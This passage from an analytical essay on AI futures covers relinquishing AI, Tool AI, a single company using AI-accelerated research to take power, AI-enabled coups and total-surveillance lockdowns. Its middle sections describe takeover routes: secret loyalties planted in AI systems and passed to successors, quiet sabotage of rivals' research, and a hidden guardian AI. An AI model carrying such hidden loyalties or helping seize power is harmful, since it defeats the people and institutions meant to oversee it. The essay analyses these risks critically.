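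Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, later simulated the same ten futures over 1,000 years. Restoration collapsed about 7.5 times on average and Living with the Land about 6.6 times. These numbers follow almost entirely from the researchers' inputs, so they aren't strong evidence against low-tech life. Living with the Land starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it runs out after 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years, recovers a tenth of its original stock, and uses that up in 24 years. Repeating this for 1,000 years gives seven collapses and 384 active years, close to the simulated averages of 6.6 collapses and 38% of the time active. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed many of these values rather than measured them. They describe Living with the Land as low-impact, yet it uses up its resources faster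 than any of the other nine futures. Out of Eden uses up nothing and therefore never collapses.

The "frugal generation" scenario in *Transition(s) 2050*, a 2021 report by the French environment agency ADEME, shows what a milder retreat might look like within a few decades. People eat about a third as much meat as they do now and use 55% less energy in 2050 than in 2015. They move from the largest cities to smaller towns and the countryside, and convert existing buildings instead of putting up new ones. They keep their hospitals, railways and computers. ADEME expects this future to depend on restrictions as well as people's choices.

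### The argument for giving up AI

The case for relinquishment depends on three premises: nobody can make advanced AI safe, people can live well without it, and people could agree to stop building it. Even if AI were proven dangerous, for example, there would be no retreat unless people could agree to one.

Joy thought that any shield against the technologies he feared would be at least as dangerous as the technologies. The physicist Aguirre (2025) has since made a similar case about AI in *Keep the Future Human*, arguing that nobody can control a superhuman system that they can neither understand nor predict. He adds that many of the dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted, because a handful of giant companies could take over much of the economy.

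The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but was more hopeful about defences. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) pointed out that people had once expected computer viruses to destroy the networks they spread through. Defences improved along with the viruses, and he put the damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought people would respond far more vigorously to something that did. The comparison with superintelligence is weak because engineers learned to stop viruses by failing thousands of times, while a single failure with a superintelligence might be final.

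That does not prove that safe AI is impossible, and nobody has proved it. A defender of relinquishment could claim, more modestly, that nobody will learn to make AI safe before somebody builds it. This is easier to believe, but it supports a long pause rather than a permanent retreat. Aguirre himself allows that people might choose to build more powerful systems once they know how to do so safely.

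The premise that nobody can make advanced AI safe also rules out the guardian AI, because nobody could safely leave it in charge of protecting humanity for centuries. If somebody could make advanced AI safe, people would no longer have to give it up to survive, and they would need another reason to live simply, such as believing it is a better way to live.

There is some evidence that people can be content with low-tech life. In *Beyond Money* (2004), the psychologists Ed Diener and Martin Seligman compared how satisfied different groups were with their lives, on a scale from 1 to 7. The Amish of Pennsylvania, who restrict their use of technology for religious reasons, averaged 5.8, the same as people on *Forbes* magazine's list of the richest Americans. The Amish of Illinois averaged 4.9, so simple living does not guarantee a high score. Both Amish groups grew up with their way of life,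 and people who had to give up a modern one might feel very differently.

Butler included an objection in *Erewhon* itself, where the only serious reply to *The Book of the Machines* treats machines as extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm and a train is a foot that 500 people can share, so destroying machines is a kind of amputation. Kurzweil's objection was more practical. He asked how many people would want to return to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives that nearly everyone led a couple of centuries ago, and whether Joy's supporters would tell cancer patients that research on their treatment had stopped.

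Kurzweil's questions are a much stronger objection to a retreat from industry than to a retreat from AI. Billions of people lived well before anyone had a capable AI system, so the premise is true of most people. It may be false of someone with a disease that only a future AI would have cured. People in a low-tech world might find it easier to stay content because they would never learn how many patients had gone without such a cure.

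Joy used biological weapons as an example to show that people could agree to stop developing a dangerous technology. The United States gave up developing them unilaterally, reasoning that they would be hard to invent but easy for others to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The American decision is a good example of a powerful country concluding that it would be safer without a weapon, but not every country kept the agreement. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors who might have found it.

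Joy's essay in Wired also describes a 1946 proposal by the United States to put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Joy expected his own proposal to be harder to enforce, because companies develop the new technologies for profit and the same work can have both harmless and harmful uses. Inspectors would have to examine private businesses on an unprecedented scale.

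His critics thought this made the idea hopeless. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from a founder of the magazine *Extropy*, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic". Kurzweil argued that broad bans would drive research underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on dangerous skills, and that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide.

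AI may be easier to stop than the technologies Joy had in mind. Developers train the strongest systems on specialised chips, and Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make these chips, so governments know which companies to watch. A laboratory can secretly grow bacteria in a few rooms, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city would be hard to hide. Stopping AI could become harder if programmers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

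People would still need a reason to agree. *60+ Possible Futures* describes a hopeful scenario, "Humanity grows up", in which people learn to cooperate across the planet and decide not to build AGI. In "Once-but-never-again AI", a system causes a catastrophe, and the survivors turn it off and make sure that nobody builds another. The survivors would have a stronger motive, but they would have to build a contented life amid the damage.

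### Food, medicine and defence

Food sets the firmest limit on how far people could retreat. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser by the Haber–Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this fertiliser fed about 48% of the world's population. If the same share holds today, a world without the fertiliser could feed a little over 4 billion people, close to the population of Restoration. Eating less meat, wasting less food and planting more beans and clover, which add nitrogen to the soil, would raise the number somewhat.

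Butler's fictional author warned that suddenly giving up steam power would be like doubling the population without any additional food. A defender can answer that the retreat could be gradual. A population stays steady at about 2.1 children per woman. If the average were 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and after two generations the figure would be about 51% of the starting generation. The total population would fall more slowly, because people live for several decades after having children. The retreat could therefore happen without famine, but it would take most of a century, and people would have to keep fertiliser factories running throughout.

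Medicine is another reason to keep some industry. Before modern medicine and sanitation, about half of all children died before they grew up, whereas today about 4% die before age five. Some treatments would be fairly easy to keep in a simpler form. Drug companies now make insulin with genetically engineered microbes, but doctors in the 1920s got it from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. A small town could not do even that alone, because it would need refrigeration, a supply of glass syringes, and someone who knew how to purify the extract.

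Natural disasters would also kill more people without advance warning. In 1970, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, at least as strong, killed about 3,400 there in 2007, after satellite forecasts and an organised warning system gave people time to reach shelters. Neither Restoration nor Living with the Land has the radar that other scenarios in the set use for planetary defence, so neither society would be likely to see a dangerous asteroid in time, let alone deflect it.

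None of this requires AI. By 1970 people had synthetic fertiliser, antibiotics and weather satellites, and had landed on the Moon, all with computers far too weak to run anything like today's AI systems. A world that went back to the technology of 1970 could feed itself and treat most infections. But it would not be very pastoral, and it would still have an electronics industry. People went from 1970s technology to AI agents in only about fifty years, and the next time they would know it could be done.

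Defenders of relinquishment therefore face a trade-off. A shallow retreat, such as Joy's proposal, keeps people alive but leaves them a few decades from AI. A deep one, such as Tegmark's Reversion, delays AI for much longer but takes away medicines and half the food supply. A techno-pastoral scenario should specify which year's technology people have kept, because nearly everything else in the scenario depends on it.

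A country that gave up AI on its own would be at the mercy of any country that had not. Erewhon can safely destroy its machines because it lies hidden behind a mountain range. A real country would need either an agreement that covered everyone or an ally willing to protect it with the technology it had rejected.

A guardian would solve several of these problems, since it could watch for asteroids and disarm a rival. But it would need electricity, spare parts and some way to make new chips, perhaps for centuries, so somebody or something would have to run an advanced industry out of sight. Eventually, none of the people it protected would understand it well enough to notice a fault. They would also have to trust its judgement about what counts as a threat, which might include a student's experiment with an old computer but not a plague that killed a tenth of humanity.

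### The Amish and Japan's guns

The Amish are the best living example of people choosing their technology. There are about 400,000 of them, nearly all in the United States. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, sets its own rules, considering how a new device would affect the community. Many districts forbid a telephone in the house but allow neighbours to share one in a shed. Members may not own cars, because cars would make it easy to drift away from the others, but they may hire a driver. Some workshops run power tools on compressed air because the rules forbid electricity from the public grid.

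The method has lasted, with roughly 85% of young people choosing to join the church as adults and the population doubling about every 20 years. A small society can evidently refuse convenient technology for generations without cutting itself off completely, and can change its mind about one device at a time.

However, the Amish depend on the country around them. They go to modern hospitals when seriously ill, buy steel and glass from ordinary factories, and rely on the United States for defence. Their young people can also leave, and those who most want a different life do, which helps keep the remaining community in agreement. If the whole world lived like the Amish, the 15% who didn't want to would have nowhere else to go, and some of them would probably want to build new technology.

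Writers on relinquishment also often cite Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, then confined gun-making to a few places and required a licence for each order. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan had deliberately gone back to the sword, and that other countries could give up dangerous weapons too.

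Historians of Japan have doubted the story that the country gave up guns. David Howell found in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to drive wild boar and deer away from their crops. The lords' armies kept guns as well. It is more accurate to say that Japan stopped improving them. Demand for better ones fell largely because the country was at peace for more than two centuries.

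Even this limited restraint depended on unusual conditions. A single government controlled the main centres of production and kept most foreigners out, and no neighbour invaded. The peace ended under foreign pressure after American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell 15 years later.

### The chance that somebody starts again

Almost everyone might keep an agreement to live without AI, but almost everyone is not enough. Suppose the world consists of 200 self-governing communities, about as many as there are countries today, and each has a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of restarting AI. That is a very law-abiding world, in which a typical community would hold out for 10,000 years. But over a century there are 200 × 100 = 20,000 opportunities to restart. If they are independent, the chance that nobody takes one is

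(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135,

or about 14%. For a 90% chance of getting through the century, each community's annual risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 190,000.

A single unreliable community can do nearly as much damage. If 199 communities never restart AI and the last has a 1% chance of restarting it each year, the chance of a century without AI is about 37%. Finding out which communities are wavering would therefore help more than raising the average level of commitment.

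Defenders have several good replies. One is that the calculation treats the communities as independent, when they would share a culture and probably a history. Suppose that, as far as anyone knows, their shared taboo is equally likely to be so strong that no community ever restarts AI or weak enough that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so each year. The average annual risk per community is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a century without AI rises to about 51%, because in half of the cases there is no danger. Planners should therefore try to find out how strong the taboo would be, rather than rely on the average risk.

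Another reply is that people who wanted to restart AI might be unable to. Making advanced chips requires very pure materials and machines that take thousands of specialised suppliers to build. A farming community could not do this by itself, and its neighbours would have years to notice it trying. This reply is stronger for a deeper retreat, but a deep retreat also brings all the harms to food supply and medicine described above.

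Inspectors could also stop attempts before they succeeded. If they stopped 95% of attempts, the annual risk from each community would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000, and the chance of a century without AI would rise from 14% to about 90%. But inspectors who could reliably find a few determined people anywhere in the world would need some of the powers of a lockdown. They would also need fairly advanced technology, and somebody would have to monitor how they used it.

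A guardian AI could carry out inspections without disturbing anyone, which is probably its main appeal. Low-tech life would then continue only because an AI stopped people from building another one.

### Keeping AI as a tool

Life with only limited AI would be very different from life after relinquishment, though the two can look similar. Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these, which he calls "Tool AI", and forbid those that match or exceed the best humans in all three. A program that designs drugs brilliantly but does nothing else would be legal, and so would a general assistant that needed a person to approve its actions.

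To keep developers within this limit, Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation anyone may use to train or run an AI system, enforced by security features in the chips themselves. Developers who combined all three properties in one system would also be strictly liable for any harm it caused, meaning a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Makers of more limited tools would get legal protection.

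The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on emerging technologies, developed the idea into a scenario called the Tool AI Pathway. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Aguirre and researchers at AI companies. It explores whether advanced tools could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The institute also worked with Metaculus to turn milestones in the scenario into forecasting questions, so readers can track whether the world is moving towards it.

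People in this future would use AI constantly, for medicine, science and education, so it belongs near the free and plural world in the grid rather than with the techno-pastoral future. It also avoids most of the losses of a retreat, since nobody has to give up fertiliser or radar. It resembles the "fine-grained" relinquishment that Kurzweil recommended in place of Joy's broad bans. His example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment.

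The drawback is that the forbidden technology remains within easy reach. A techno-pastoral community would have to rebuild an industry before it could restart AI, whereas a company with excellent tools already has the chips, data and engineers. It might only need to link several tools together and let them act without approval. The caps would have to hold even though many people could profit from breaking them, and officials would have to keep deciding how much independence to allow.

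The line has also become harder to draw since Aguirre proposed it in March 2025. He described autonomy then as the property where AI lagged, so governments could have kept people in control mostly by banning something that didn't exist yet. By the end of 2026, AI agents were in ordinary use. Governments that wanted only tools would now have to remove some autonomy from systems that people already rely on, which is the same difficulty Butler's Erewhonians had with steam.

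## The single-developer future: one company controls the strongest AI

A company with excellent AI tools might link them together and use them to design better AI. If this succeeded and the company kept the results to itself, the single-developer future could begin without anyone outside noticing. The products it sells might hardly change for months.

### How a research lead turns into power

The process starts when one company's AI systems do enough AI research to speed it up. They write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, and the better systems that result speed up the research again. Other developers may be using AI in the same way, but until it speeds up their research as much, the first company's systems improve faster than theirs and its lead widens.

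The company then has to decide whether to sell its best system, and it has good reasons not to. Rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers, a technique called distillation, so every release helps them catch up. The company may also gain more from using its chips for research than from serving customers. Its leaders might sincerely believe that the system is too dangerous to release. If the company withholds it, everyone else keeps using an older system and cannot tell how much better the private one is.

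A company with a large lead in AI could gain economic power first. It could run millions of copies of a system that does skilled work better than people do, and use them to trade, invent products and undercut whole industries. It could also shape opinion, because someone who asks an AI assistant about a new law can't easily tell whether the company has biased the answer. Military power would be harder to get, since companies don't have armies. But a system that found flaws in computers faster than their owners could fix them would be a weapon, and governments would want whatever else it could design.

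Any of these steps could fail. Research might speed up only a little, a rival might be a few weeks behind, or the company might need its customers' money too badly to stop selling.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The usual terms for where this process could end come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its territory, including taxation.

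A company with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton but might choose not to. A singleton also doesn't have to come from a company. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and goes almost unnoticed. The hidden guardian in the techno-pastoral future and a worldwide authority that enforced a lockdown could therefore each be a singleton. Whether life under a singleton is good depends on who makes the decisions and how.

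The single-developer future can also occur without a singleton. A company might ignore any court that ruled against it but leave governments to collect taxes and run schools. Planners should specify which version they mean, because a plan that relies on help from a foreign government might work if the company dominates one country but not if it dominates all of them.

### What a six-month lead is worth

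Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI begins to make its research four times as fast. The rival gets the same speed-up when its own AI reaches that level. The table shows each company's progress relative to that level, in months of research at the ordinary speed.

| Months since the leader's research sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap in progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level |
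|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 6 months |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 6 months |

After six months the leader is 24 months of ordinary progress ahead. Two years ago, in December 2024, the best public systems managed about half of the software tasks that take a person somewhat less than an hour. A company limited to those systems would stand little chance against one with the AI agents of December 2026. But the rival's research now also runs four times as fast, so it will reach the leader's current level in six months. If the leader means to seize control, it has to act before then.

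The calendar lead stays at six months only if the rival can follow at the same speed. If the leader has bought so many chips that the rival's research runs only twice as fast as usual, the rival needs 12 months to match the leader's first 24 months of progress, and its calendar lag grows by a month for every month the leader works. If stolen or published ideas instead let the rival move eight times as fast as usual, it makes the same progress in three months and catches up when the leader is 12 months past the starting point. Control of chips and secrets may therefore matter more than the size of the initial lead.

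A company could do a lot with software in six months. It can copy a program in minutes, and could break into computer networks or run a persuasion campaign within weeks. Physical construction takes much longer. AI might design a better chip factory in an afternoon, but workers would still have to pour the concrete and install machines that take a year to make.

The United States had a much longer lead in nuclear weapons, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949. In those four years it neither dominated the world nor stopped the Soviet programme. It probably had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and few Americans wanted another war. An AI lead might be easier to use, since a company could run as many copies of a system as its chips allowed. The company might also settle for a smaller goal than conquest, such as quietly sabotaging its rival's research, which would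 give it more time.

### Taking over one country

Seizing one government would be much easier than dominating the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, far fewer people would be able to refuse.

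Davidson and his colleagues identify several ways AI could make a coup easier. The head of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that obey him or her personally, even when an order is illegal. A few people inside an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties, so that the systems appeared to serve every customer while really serving those few people. If these systems helped train their successors, the successors might inherit the loyalties. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI that was exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

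These advantages could help officers stage a traditional military coup or help an elected leader remove checks on his power one by one. They could also help a private group build up its own forces until the state could no longer stop it. A company's executives would be well placed to build secret loyalties into its AI systems and reserve the best systems for themselves. A president could more easily demand obedient systems for the army and the civil service, so the executives and the president might find it useful to work together.

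This work shows how a coup could happen, but it is not evidence that anyone is planning one. Much of the argument depends on armed forces and civil services handing important work to AI without checking it properly. Armies usually adopt new technology slowly, and generals have reason to distrust software that one company controls. But plotters would not need the whole army, since coups have often succeeded with only a small part of one.

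A secret loyalty would make the six-month limit less important. The people who planted it could wait for years while governments installed the systems, even though their rivals might have caught up by then. The outcome would depend on whether anybody had inspected the systems thoroughly enough to find the loyalty.

### How close the leading developers are

In late 2026, no developer has a six-month lead on public tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points on that scale and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, a lead of perhaps a month or two. OpenAI's model was ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's in software engineering. Both companies have since released better models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which share the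 top of the index.

The ranking of models also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering, the skill a developer would most need to speed up its own research.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

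Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some of the areas that matter for seizing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The larger estimate is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

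If open-weight models keep up this pace, anything a developer sells today will be available to everyone in less than a year, without the developer's permission. That would make it hard for one developer to gain control by selling AI. A developer that sold nothing could still gain control, because followers learn a good deal from what the leaders release.

These comparisons also cover only the models that outsiders can test, while developers use their new models before anyone else does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" before release. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic has a good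 reason to restrict the less guarded version, and outsiders can still get it, so it is far from secret. But one company already decides who may use some of the strongest capabilities.

Developers also disagree about how much AI is speeding up their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent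 gains.

The reports may conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic measured who leads the work and Google DeepMind measured how fast the results improve. If AI does a share *p* of the research and does it *s* times as fast as people would, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With *p* at 26%, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast even if AI did its share instantly, unless AI also helped people with the remaining 74%. To reach the fourfold speed-up in the example, AI could do 80% of the work sixteen times as fast. Anthropic's figure also relies on ratings by its own models, so it is a rough guide. But if the growth since February continues, the limit will soon be much higher.

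Some evidence also suggests that the best public models are poor independent researchers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This makes a runaway lead less likely for now, though a model can be useful for research long before it can do a researcher's job.

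### Chips, money and governments

A developer that wanted to escape outside control would also have to keep its computers running, and other companies own many of them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at about $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the leases alone equal more than six years of revenue. Anthropic can't stop selling its models and devote all its chips to research unless someone else pays for its computing.

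Investors might help pay for the leases. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to net about $117 billion from selling shares in November 2026, which would cover a little over a quarter of the leases. A company that persuaded investors it was about to build superintelligence could perhaps raise far more.

Suppliers could check a developer by refusing to deliver chips or by locking it out of a data centre. But they make money when the developer grows. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered it financing to help with the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares on 20 November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and also competes with Anthropic, so it would have a strong motive to stop Anthropic from getting too far ahead. But it might not use its power over Anthropic for the public's benefit.

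A supplier would also have to act in time. Chips last for years, so a company that owned enough of them could get through six months without a delivery. The company would find it harder to resist a landlord who could turn off its electricity.

Governments have much more direct power. They can restrict chip exports, send inspectors, take control of a data centre and arrest executives, and no AI company in late 2026 could stop them. But officials must know what the company has built and be willing to use these powers. They might not be willing if the army already depended on the company's AI, or if the president hoped to share in the company's power.

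The evidence so far suggests that no single developer will capture control soon. The leading developers are closely matched, their research still needs people, and they depend on suppliers and governments that could stop them. Most of this could change within a year or two, and the first changes would be in what developers have not released, which is the hardest part to see.

### Could one careful company be trusted?

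Some people would welcome a single leader if it were careful. When several companies are level, each may fear that a month of testing will let another overtake it. A company with a long lead could pause to study its system without falling behind. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, sees this pressure in today's market. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), she asks whether developers will reconsider their safeguards as competition grows, including from Chinese models that are likely to answer anything.

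Bostrom argues more generally that a good singleton could end arms races and prevent other disasters that happen when many independent powers fail to cooperate. It could also stop a small group from using a new technology to take most of the world's resources. People might live very well under it, as they do in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, where a small committee controls superintelligence.

The leading company may not be a careful one, because testing takes time and a developer that does less of it has a better chance of leading. If a careful leader uses four months of a six-month lead to check its system, it has two months left to prevent less careful rivals from building something dangerous. It might then be tempted to stop them by force, and even if it was founded to make AI safe, it would have the same powers as a company that wanted to rule.

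Anthropic's filing to sell shares gives some evidence of what a developer with a safety mission would do under pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company is unwilling to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Its business plan depends on having AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic isn't far ahead, so this doesn't settle what it would do with a long lead. But it suggests that a company can sincerely worry about the process described in this section and still feel it must take part.

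Good intentions would not be enough either. Bostrom points out that when a single country adopts a ruinous policy, other countries can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to places that are doing better. A singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks, whether it was bad or well-meaning but seriously mistaken. He adds that people who set up a singleton by prior agreement might share its benefits more fairly than a group that won control through a technological lead. This is a good argument for international cooperation, but offers little support for letting one company win.

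### Anthropic's structure as a test case

Defenders of a careful developer can reply that the public need not rely on the good character of the developer's leaders if a board or a trust can overrule them. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 describes one of the most elaborate attempts at such a check. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. An independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and uses AI.

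The company's seven founders hold most of the remaining power. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they jointly control one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything shareholders decide, including who fills the other three board seats. The share loses this power once the group holding it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the founders can decide how to vote the share.

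Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes. With a smaller stake, they would have less financial reason to put profit first, but their voting majority means that investors can't remove them however badly they perform.

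On paper, then, the trust rather than the founders controls the board. But its majority is only one seat. If the trust appoints a new director to that seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. If the director in the seat sided with the founders and the employees supported them, the founders would have four votes out of seven. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

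The trust was not using all of its power when the company filed. One of its four board seats was empty, as was one of the five trustee positions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) notes that the rules before the share sale let the chief executive break a tie on the board. The board had three directors from the trust and three others, so an even split would have left the decision to him.

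Controlling the board also gives only indirect control of the AI. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another officer normally make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a system's risks well enough to go ahead. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that the board and the trust must both approve in one case, when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses. Otherwise, a trust that objected would have to work through its directors, who could replace the chief executive. That might take weeks or months. If it took three months and research were running four times as fast as usual, the company would make a year's ordinary progress in that time.

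Outsiders can do little to make the trust act. Sharma reports that shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before they can sue to enforce the trust agreement. A holding that size would cost many tens of billions of dollars at November's share price.

The choice of trustees is therefore crucial. The trustees include a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and a leader in global health. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor, who called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could make them more loyal to the mission or less independent of the people they are meant to check.

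A formal check on an AI developer failed at OpenAI, where the board's legal authority was of little use once staff and investors opposed it. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so the episode doesn't show that the board was right.

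OpenAI has since strengthened its rules. Stokel-Walker reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can now appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and that its safety committee can halt the release of a model. But many of the same people sit on both boards, and the chief executive or his deputy still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Halting a release also doesn't prevent the company from using the model for its own research, unless the committee intervenes there too.

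AI could weaken these arrangements further. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had power because the company could not function without them, and the employee vote at Anthropic depends on staff remaining numerous and independent. If AI systems did most of the research, a chief executive could lose half the staff and keep the company running. He might also need less from investors if the systems earned enough money. A trust could still dismiss him, and a court could confirm its right to do so. But if the company's systems obeyed only him, someone would have to make them obey his replacement.

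## The lockdown future: safety through total surveillance

A government that feared what an AI company might build could ban everyone from building it. Enforcing the ban would be harder than passing it, because the government would have to find violators before they finished. In the lockdown future, an authority watches people closely enough to do that. The easier the dangerous technology is to make, the more closely the authority has to watch. AI may help people build dangerous things, but it also makes surveillance much cheaper.

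### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for such an authority, from Bostrom's (2019) *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Bostrom asks what would happen if someone drew a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided one so far by luck rather than by careful policy, and they cannot un-invent a technology once they have drawn it.

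Nuclear weapons show what a black ball might look like. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines different physics, in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep this secret for long, since other physicists would rediscover it, and they could not confiscate all the world's glass. The few people who want to destroy a city would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

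Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

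The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes almost impossible. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely: many pursue money or power, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

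He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could exploit these weaknesses.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Close surveillance of individuals in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states or organisations gain by causing devastation | Nuclear weapons that strongly favour whoever strikes first | A global authority that can restrain them |
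| 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real problem | A global agreement, usually with ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that causes a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

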